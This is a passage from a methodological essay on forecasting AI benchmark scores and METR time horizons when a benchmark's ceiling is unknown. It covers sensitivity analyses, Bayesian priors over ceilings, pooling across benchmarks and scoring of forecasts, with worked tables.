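With Easy alone, changing the assumed ceiling by five points changes the estimate by nearly two years of progress. The strong model has 7.6 points left to gain under the higher ceiling and 2.6 under the lower one, and the formula converts that gap into a large difference in ability.

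Hard removes much of the problem because the strong model scores in the middle of Hard's range. Some of the problem remains because the medium model's score on Easy determines how difficult Hard appears to be. The four scores also aren't enough to identify the right ceiling, because the joint fit misses the strong model's score on Easy by a little over one standard error under both ceilings.

The gap between the two models changes by less than 0.1 units. In this example, the wrong ceiling distorts the estimates of the models' capability much more than the estimate of the improvement from one to the next. An index with enough unsaturated benchmarks can measure recent progress well even if some older benchmarks contain errors.

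A forecaster also needs to know the ceiling to convert capability back into a benchmark score. A correct forecast of capability would still give the wrong date for reaching 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified if the forecaster didn't know how many of its tasks were faulty.

### When models outgrow METR's tasks

METR doesn't have to combine benchmarks, but it needs tasks that the best models fail. According to a March 2026 note from METR, its suite of about 230 tasks contained none longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the others.

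If a model still completes most of the longest tasks, its horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 percent, lies beyond the data and has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. Suppose a model completes 80 percent of eight-hour tasks and the suite has almost nothing longer. In METR's formula, its horizon is then 8 × 4^(1/β) hours, where β is the steepness of the curve. The horizon is 40 hours if β is 0.86, the value implied by METR's early results, 25 hours if β is 1.2, and 81 hours if β is 0.6.

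Short tasks help determine β, so better results on them can lower a model's estimated horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR changed all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the fitted curve became steeper and reached 50 percent at a shorter task length.

The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its upper end was more than twice the length of the longest task. An interval that wide counts as poorly constrained on the index that Karami and colleagues proposed for epidemic models. Cotra advised against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, and METR then warned in May about horizons above 16 hours.

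The March note also tested how far other reasonable choices would move the estimates for recent models.

| Change to the analysis | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Other curves for success against task length | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others | Lower for most recent models |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | About 30% lower, possibly 0–60% | About 20% higher, possibly 0–50% |
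| Task lengths capped at eight hours | 10–15% lower | Little affected |

The drop for Opus 4.6 on private tasks came almost entirely from excluding RE-Bench, whose tasks are public. Opus 4.6 had done much better on those tasks than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate. But a handful of tasks can greatly affect the result when few others are difficult enough.

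Errors in task lengths matter because METR probably overestimated the length of some of the longest tasks on the list. According to the note, 80 percent of individual human attempts fell within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates fell within a factor of four.

Most of these changes would lower recent 50 percent horizons, but the new estimates generally stayed within METR's published intervals. According to the note, the choice of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty, often shifting estimates by a factor of two in either direction. METR had seen this in January, when revising its task set lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent and shortened the doubling time for models released since 2024 from 109 to 89 days.

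### Is an hour always the same size?

In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results, replacing its straight-line link between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data. This is how they found the nearly flat stretch between two and 30 minutes. The spline models predicted results on left-out tasks better than METR's method on all 12 measures tried. The improvement was largest for systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95 percent intervals.

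The reanalysis also estimated each system's ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost matched the points on METR's original graph, and were closer to them than the new time horizons were. METR's graph may therefore be closer to a capability index, like Epoch AI's, than its axis in hours suggests.

This is reassuring for anyone who only wants to know whether AI is improving steadily, but it complicates forecasts of when AI will complete month-long tasks. Nobody has measured how difficulty rises with length on these tasks beyond 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship should stay the same. Horizons could jump from a week to several months after a modest gain in ability if the relationship flattens, or stall while models keep improving if it steepens.

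### Uncertain horizons, steadier doubling times

METR treats the time humans take on each task as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped that assumption and calculated how the uncertainty in those times affects the horizons and the doubling time.

The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

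A systematic error multiplies every time horizon by about the same number, which moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 moves the date of reaching any given horizon by about four months. An error of the same relative size in a benchmark's ceiling could change the forecast from reaching a given score next year to never reaching it.

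ErnestScribbler also found that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, since a task that some people couldn't finish is probably harder than the completion times of successful attempts indicate. METR had excluded those attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. This correction is about as large as the reduction METR estimated for errors in task lengths, so the two could roughly cancel.

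The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers. The recorded times for harder tasks would then be too short compared with those for easier ones, and the trend would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

### Longer tasks and tasks without an answer key

In March, Cotra doubted that her colleagues could build software tasks hard enough to measure the best models through the end of 2026. Agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take one person weeks or months, although the results weren't perfect.

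METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, says in its title that capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks it estimated would take people far longer than the original ones. METR still rated difficulty by how long people take. The longer tasks allowed it to report time horizons of about a working week, well above the old 16-hour limit.

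Longer tasks take more human work to measure. METR's earlier tasks typically had about four human attempts each. At that rate, timing a 40-hour task takes 160 hours of skilled work, and timing a month-long task takes four months of work. METR can estimate the lengths instead, but its March note shows how inaccurate such estimates can be.

Open-ended tasks are harder to score because no program can check the answer. METR's staff had to judge the evaluations that models designed, and found none of them useful. METR also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answers, so models may improve more slowly on open-ended tasks.

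Researchers have also tried to get more information out of tasks that models already solve. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether the way a model solves easy questions shows how it will do on hard ones. The researchers divided past models into half-year groups and called a question saturated if the three best models in one group had all solved it. They then used only correct solutions to saturated questions to predict how capable the next group's models were on the remaining questions.

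The best method had an AI judge compare pairs of solutions. Across 16 models, a baseline that used only scores had 5.3 times as much squared error. That baseline was easy to beat, though, because it gave every new model the average capability of the previous group, in effect assuming no progress. A forecaster would want to know whether the method also beats a simple trend line.

The judge was less reliable over longer stretches of history. In mathematics and science, it did no better than the baseline in four of the ten periods tested. Judges from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, the same models on which the crude backtest of the capability index failed. A new training method can change how solutions look as well as how good they are.

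### The threshold becomes the contested number

On an ordinary benchmark, a forecaster can give people the test and use their score as the human-level threshold. A capability index has no such obvious threshold. Ho and colleagues admit that a capability of 2.6 means little by itself, so they compare it with familiar models and time horizons. They could place human experts on the same scale, but a chemist would get a very different capability from a chemistry test than from a programming test.

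Time horizons are easier to interpret, but they don't provide a human-level threshold either, because a longer task is just one that takes people more time. The forecaster has to decide what length of task would show that an AI system could do a whole job.

The time horizon an AI system needs for long software projects depends partly on how easily they divide into short tasks. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. If most software projects divide almost as easily, a system with a horizon of a few weeks might handle them, but it might need a horizon of years if each part depends on what a programmer learned from earlier parts. METR's tasks also suit someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, and experienced employees often finish similar work faster.

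Lifland and Jurkovic faced this question in their second forecasting method for *AI 2027*, which extrapolated time horizons. Their two central estimates of the horizon needed for a superhuman coder were 1.5 months and 10 years, or about 250 and 20,000 working hours, which differ by a factor of 80. If AI's time horizon were 40 hours in November 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach the shorter estimate in about September 2027 and the longer one in about July 2029.

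The next table shows how far this disagreement and the measurement uncertainties each shift a crossing date, at METR's recent doubling time and at its original one.

| Source of disagreement | Factor | Shift if horizons double every 3.6 months | Shift if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other success curves, 35% lower horizon | 1.5 | 2 months | 4 months |
| Private tasks only, 40% lower horizon | 1.7 | 3 months | 5 months |
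| Systematic error in human times | 2.3 | 4 months | 8 months |
| Requiring 80% success instead of 50% | 5 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Threshold of 10 years instead of 1.5 months | 80 | 23 months | 44 months |

The choice of threshold affects the forecast far more than any of the measurement choices. At the recent pace, even raising the threshold by a factor of 80 delays the forecast date by less than two years, but this assumes the pace continues far beyond the longest tasks anyone has measured. METR could reduce the measurement errors by timing more people on more long tasks, but a forecaster still wouldn't know whether a programmer's job requires a horizon of six weeks or ten years. That depends on how the work is organised and how much of it a newcomer could do.

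## How to forecast when the ceiling is unknown

A forecaster who needs a date for a particular benchmark score can't switch to a scale without a ceiling, but several methods limit the harm from guessing the ceiling wrong. Some add information that early scores lack, while others only show how much the forecast date depends on the guess.

### Looking for the ceiling outside the curve

Forecasters can usually learn more about the ceiling from the test itself than from the scores. They can audit the questions, ask experts to estimate the best possible score, or count the questions that at least one model has solved.

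An audit gives an upper limit on the score, assuming that no model passes a faulty question. The share of questions ever solved gives a lower limit, since a solved question can't be impossible. Computing both is useful because they can contradict each other. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified implied a ceiling of 83.6 percent, but the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved 87 percent of the tasks. Either the audit labeled some valid tasks as faulty or some models had passed faulty tasks, perhaps with the help of leaked answers.

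Epoch AI adjusts for known benchmark errors in its capability index by rescaling scores so that the highest possible score counts as 100 percent. For the old version of FrontierMath, it uses error rates of 43 percent for Tiers 1 to 3 and 40 percent for Tier 4. This raises GPT-5.4 Pro's record on the old Tier 4 from 38 percent to about 63 percent, which closes half of the gap to the 88 percent that Claude Fable 5 scored on the corrected version.

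Dividing scores by the ceiling gives wrong results when models get credit for faulty questions. For example, Claude Opus 5 scored 97 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and dividing that by a ceiling of 83.6 percent gives an impossible 116 percent.

An open-ended benchmark like RE-Bench has no answer key to audit, so the forecaster has to rely on expert estimates of the ceiling, as Lifland did to defend his figure of 2.0. These estimates can differ so much that the choice between them determines whether AI is forecast to reach the threshold at all. They also describe the highest attainable score, and today's methods may stall well below it. To judge that risk, a forecaster has to understand what is driving progress. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* also prefers this approach to relying on how long a trend has lasted.

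### Allowing for ceilings below the threshold

Outside evidence rarely narrows the ceiling to a single number, so the forecaster needs a prior, which is a list of possible ceilings with a probability for each. The list should include ceilings below the threshold unless there is a good reason to exclude them. The forecaster then works out the crossing date for each ceiling. The chance of crossing by a given date is the total probability of the ceilings that lead to a crossing by then.

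It helps to build the prior from two separate questions: how high could a perfect system score, and how likely is AI to stall below that level until some stated year? An audit can help answer the first but provides almost no evidence about the second. Naming a year avoids the claim that AI will "never" reach a score, since a new method could end the stall.

Forecasters should report the chance of no crossing separately from the date. In the invented series from the RE-Bench dispute, the record is 0.3 one year and 0.6 the next, and the threshold is 1.5. If a forecaster considers ceilings of 1.4, 1.51, 1.75 and 2.25 equally likely, the chance of no crossing is 25 percent, and the average wait if AI does reach 1.5 is 3.4 years.

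Either number can mislead without the other. If the forecaster becomes more pessimistic and lowers the ceiling of 1.51 to 1.45, the chance of no crossing doubles to 50 percent. But the average wait falls to 2.3 years, because it no longer includes the slowest of the three crossings. Someone who saw only the average wait would think the forecaster had become more optimistic.

### What one more score can teach

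The forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update this prior when the next yearly score comes in. They multiply the probability of each ceiling by the probability of seeing that score if the ceiling were correct, then rescale the results to add up to 100 percent.

This requires an assumption about measurement error. The two published RE-Bench averages for Gemini 3 Pro differ by 0.09, so take that as the standard error and assume that errors follow a bell curve. Each probability is then multiplied by

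exp(−(new score − predicted score)² / (2 × 0.09²))

If the new score is 1.04, a ceiling of 2.25 gets a factor of 1 because it predicted exactly that score. A ceiling of 1.4 predicted 0.94, so it gets a factor of 0.56. The table shows the result for two possible scores.

| Ceiling | Predicted next score | Years from 0.6 to 1.5 | Probability before | After a score of 0.96 | After a score of 1.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
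| 1.4 | 0.94 | never | 25% | 27% | 18% |
| 1.51 | 0.96 | 5.5 | 25% | 28% | 22% |
| 1.75 | 0.99 | 2.6 | 25% | 26% | 28% |
| 2.25 | 1.04 | 2.0 | 25% | 19% | 32% |

After a year, the chance of no crossing has moved from 25 percent to either 27 or 18 percent, and the chance of crossing within three years of the 0.6 score has moved from 50 percent to either 45 or 60 percent. All four ceilings are still plausible.

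Even this small update is too confident, because it treats the first two scores as exact. An error of 0.09 in the second score would shift the predicted third score by about 0.2, which is twice the gap between the highest and lowest predictions in the table.

More accurate testing would help. If the standard error were 0.03 and the first two scores were exact, a new score of 1.04 would cut the chance of no crossing to below 1 percent. Averaging nine independent repeats would reduce purely random error to that level, but it wouldn't remove differences in how testers set up the benchmark.

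Early in the curve, even a huge number of measurements may not be enough to estimate the ceiling well. A reader commenting on Cook's *Trying to fit a logistic curve* simulated 10,000 noisy measurements, all from the part of a logistic curve below about 12 percent of its ceiling. With a weak prior, the 90 percent interval for the growth rate ran from 0.91 to 1.01, close to the true value of 1, but the ceiling remained poorly determined.

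### A table of dates instead of one date

A forecaster who doesn't trust any prior can publish the crossing date for a range of ceilings and let readers apply their own probabilities. The range has to include ceilings below the threshold. Lifland and Jurkovic tested ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25, none of which were below it. The forecast should also include a curve with no ceiling, to show the earliest date that the recent growth rate allows.

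The next table does this for the invented series. It also varies the latest score by 0.05 in each direction, so readers can compare the effect of the ceiling with the effect of a modest measurement error.

| Ceiling | Years to 1.5 if the latest score is 0.55 | If it is 0.60 | If it is 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2.25 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1.75 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 1.51 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
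| 1.4 | never | never | never |

For ceilings of 1.75 and above, measurement error matters about as much as the choice of ceiling. For ceilings near the threshold, the choice of ceiling matters far more. So if experts agree that scores of 2 or more are attainable, better measurements of recent models would help. If experts suspect a ceiling near 1.5, the forecaster should study the tasks.

A table like this doesn't show which rows are likely, so readers can choose the date they prefer. But it is easy to make, and a row for a ceiling of 1.4 would have prevented much of the argument over *AI 2027*.

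### Averaging over curve shapes

Every curve so far has been logistic, but the shape of the curve is uncertain too. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 curves recommended in the literature for forecasting new technologies and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection point comes. In tests on simulated data, they found it easier to identify a class of suitable curves than the single best curve, and they took this as a reason to combine forecasts. A benchmark forecaster may struggle to identify even the class if scores have not yet reached the inflection point.

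Choosing the curve that best fits the existing data can make a forecast worse. Benzekry, Lamont and colleagues (2014), in *Classical Mathematical Models for Description and Prediction of Experimental Tumor Growth*, compared growth curves on tumours in 54 mice. The generalised logistic curve, which has an extra shape parameter, was among the best at describing the full data. But when they fitted it to only the first few measurements, it had the lowest average success rate of all the curves they tested for prediction. It was flexible enough to follow small early slowdowns, so it often levelled off much too soon.

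The forecaster should average probabilities rather than dates, because a date can't be averaged with "never". In the earlier example with records of 40, 60 and 75 percent, the Gompertz curve reaches 90 percent after 1.8 years and the logistic curve never does. Weighting the two curves equally gives a 50 percent chance of reaching 90 percent within two years, before allowing for noise.

Weights are hard to set because fit to past data is a poor guide. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's time-horizon data that are similar over the past but give very different forecasts. Their scores on a logarithmic measure of how well they predict data left out of the fit differ by at most about six points, which the analysis treats as a tie. A common formula for turning such scores into weights would still give the best curve about 400 times the weight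 of the worst. Equal weights are cruder, but readers won't mistake them for something the data showed.

Averaging several curves can't correct an error that they all share. A forecaster who averages smooth S-curves still assumes that gains start to slow early, so it makes sense to include at least one curve on which they don't. Ho and colleagues tried one such curve as an alternative to their S-curve, a straight line in capability that stops at 100 percent.

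### Borrowing information from other benchmarks

A forecaster can fit several benchmarks together in a hierarchical model. Each benchmark has its own ceiling and growth rate, but the forecaster assumes that these come from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from all the benchmarks. When a new benchmark has few scores, its estimated ceiling and growth rate are close to the average of the others. Its own scores count for more as they accumulate.

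Suppose the ceilings of completed benchmarks average 92 percent, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a fit to a new benchmark's early scores gives a ceiling of 70 percent, with a standard error of 20 points. Weighting each estimate by one over its squared uncertainty gives the completed benchmarks 25 times the weight of the new one, and the pooled ceiling is 91 percent. Pooling avoids a forecast of an early plateau, but nearly all of the information comes from the completed benchmarks.

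Benzekry and colleagues show how much this can help. They split their mice at random into two groups, learned the typical range of each parameter from the full tumour curves in one group, and used it to predict tumours in the other from three measurements each. They repeated the split 100 times. For lung tumours and a power-law curve, this was the share of predictions that met their accuracy standard:

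| What they predicted | Each tumour fitted alone | With information from other tumours |
|---|---|---|
| The next day | 57% | 90% |
| Seven days ahead | 6% | 51% |
| The whole remaining curve | 15% | 63% |

The benefit shrank with more measurements from the tumour itself, and it depended on the curve. One three-parameter curve predicted breast tumours less accurately with the extra information, because its average parameters didn't describe a typical tumour. The best curve for breast tumours gained nothing because its predictions were already good. The power law gained the most. It has no ceiling, so the improvement came from better estimates of how growth slows rather than where it stops.

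Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information*, found a similar benefit with S-curves. They used case counts from 40 countries up to 14 May 2020 and held back between two and 28 days of data to predict. Models that pooled data across countries beat separate fits for each country at every horizon, and their advantage tended to grow with the length of the forecast. Adding facts about each country to the pooled model made little difference to its accuracy.

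The same model then estimated the final number of cases in the United States at 1.76 million, when the country had already recorded 1.42 million. The count passed that estimate within about three weeks and eventually exceeded 100 million. The model had less than four months of data from any country, so the data contained little information about later waves. Forecasts that pool benchmarks have the same weakness if something new, such as reasoning models, affects all the benchmarks at once.

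The choice of benchmarks for the pool can also bias the result. Forecasters know the ceiling best for benchmarks that AI has nearly solved, but a pool of those alone makes long stalls look rarer than they are. Even a fair pool can give a poor estimate for an unusual test. An average of 92 percent would have been far too high for the old FrontierMath, where more than 40 percent of the problems had errors.

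It isn't obvious which benchmarks resemble each other. In a regression by Akhtar and colleagues, a benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation, while task format had no strong effect. That is some reason to match benchmarks by age and size rather than format, though the study's measure of saturation doesn't use the true ceiling. To check whether it matters that AI companies optimise for some benchmarks, Ho and colleagues compared capabilities estimated from the benchmarks that leading companies report with those estimated from the rest. The first set of estimates was slightly higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

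With only a few benchmarks, a forecaster using a hierarchical model may be unable to distinguish real differences between them from noise. Browning, Drovandi and colleagues (2022) treat this as something to check before relying on such a model, in *Efficient inference and identifiability analysis for differential equation models with random parameters*. Epoch AI's capability index already pools benchmarks, and the group moved it to a Bayesian model in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*.

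### When and what to measure

Qi and Baker (2025), in *Optimal experimental design for parameter estimation in the presence of observation noise*, studied when to take measurements to best estimate the parameters of a logistic curve. Their curve starts at 4.5, levels off at 50 and runs for 80 units of time. With independent errors, the best plan was to take two groups of measurements in the first 20 units and a third group near the end, when the curve is almost flat. Five measurements placed this way were enough to estimate all three parameters. Five evenly spaced measurements were enough to estimate the ceiling, but not the growth rate or the starting level.

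Cook simulated the effect of missing late measurements by drawing 16 noisy points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, repeating this up to 1,000 times for each stretch of the curve.

| Points drawn from the start up to | Fitted ceilings |
|---|---|
| 12% of the ceiling | the program found no solution |
| 50% | the program found no solution |
| 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

Adding more data points didn't make the program succeed where it had failed. Cook concludes that a few points spread along the curve are more useful than many at one end. In the early fits by Sandberg and colleagues, the estimated ceiling tended to be about twice the current level, so a fitted ceiling is best treated as a lower limit while growth is still accelerating.

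Qi and Baker also studied errors that carry over from one measurement to the next, as they do in a running record. With such correlated errors, measurements taken close together add less information, and the best plan spreads most of them over the first half of the period. Wrongly treating the errors as independent made the intervals too narrow for the ceiling and too wide for the growth rate. A standard fit to frontier scores may therefore make the ceiling look more certain than it is.

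A benchmark forecaster can choose what to measure now to help locate the ceiling. Liu and colleagues suggest taking two sets of parameters that fit the existing data and designing the next experiment so that their predictions differ as much as possible. Ceilings of 85 and 100 percent may imply nearly the same score next month, but only the 100 percent ceiling implies that all the remaining questions have answers. The forecaster would learn more by having experts check those questions, or by giving a strong model many attempts at them, than by testing another average model on the whole benchmark.

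Recording more than the total score can help too. In simulated epidemics, Karami and colleagues estimated the rates of disease progression and recovery much better when they had counts of infectious and recovered people as well as new cases. Separate scores for easy and hard questions might similarly help with a benchmark, by showing whether the total is flat because models have no easy questions left to get right or because they have stopped improving on the hard ones too.

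### Forecasting the next score

Forecasters can also predict the frontier score on a fixed date a few months away. In the invented series, the predicted score for next year is nearly the same under all four ceilings, so a forecaster can give a useful answer without knowing which ceiling is right. Forecasters also see the result soon enough to learn from it.

A good procedure is to publish a range or a set of probabilities, save the data and code, and compare the forecast with the result. For a yes-or-no question, forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. Someone who gives a 70 percent chance that the record will pass 1.0 scores 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it doesn't. The forecaster should also score a simple baseline, such as a forecast that repeats last year's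 gain, because any method looks good when benchmark scores barely move.

Accurate short-term forecasts are still weak evidence that a method can predict distant dates. Benzekry and colleagues' separate fits predicted the next day far better than they predicted the whole remaining curve, and accurate 12-hour forecasts on EdgeBench didn't show that the fitted ceilings were right.

Refitting the curve after each new score gives some warning that its long-term forecast may be unreliable. *Long-term forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic* does the same with case counts from two Brazilian states, fitting the same type of S-curve to data up to 28 May, 10 June and 29 June 2020 and comparing the long-run projections. The curve matched past cases closely, but for São Paulo state it gave a final total of 2,276,152 cases. The researchers call such estimates mathematically correct but highly unrealistic.

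NECSI, a research institute for complex systems, is more optimistic about this kind of check. It fitted S-curves to customers' orders and to the use of terms in American legislative bills, and it treats parameters that stop changing as a strong sign that growth has passed its inflection point. It considers the estimates unreliable for customers still early in their growth and uses a placeholder date for them instead.

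A forecaster can borrow that rule and not report a fitted ceiling until it has stayed roughly the same through several new scores. This would filter out many bad estimates, but the forecaster still couldn't tell a final plateau from a long pause like the one on OSWorld.

### Keeping judgement visible

All these methods leave room for judgement, and forecasters disagree about how much to allow. Lifland made a good argument for adjusting a fitted curve by intuition. A forecaster may know things that a curve fitted to past scores leaves out, such as that a company is about to release a stronger model, that some tasks are faulty or that nobody has tested the latest systems.

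Judgement has sometimes done much better than a formula. For RE-Bench at the end of 2025, the AI 2025 survey's median forecast was almost exactly right, while Pimpale and colleagues' curve was far too low. On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the other two benchmarks that both covered, the curve was slightly closer than the survey. But the survey median combines hundreds of opinions, so it doesn't show how well a single forecaster's adjustments would do.

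The critic of *AI 2027* was also right that adjusting a date can obscure how it was derived. *AI 2027* replaced the fitted curve with judgement, and in doing so dropped the small chance that scores would never cross the threshold. Readers could not tell from the final dates that this chance had been dropped.

Forecasters can keep the benefit of judgement by publishing the unadjusted forecast next to the adjusted one, with a reason for each change. In the invented series, a forecaster might start with 2.6 years from the curve with a ceiling of 1.75, add five months because no model has set a record lately, and arrive at three years. The forecaster would also list the chance of no crossing before and after the adjustment. If the forecaster also publishes both versions of next-score predictions and scores them, a few years of results would show whether the adjustments usually help.
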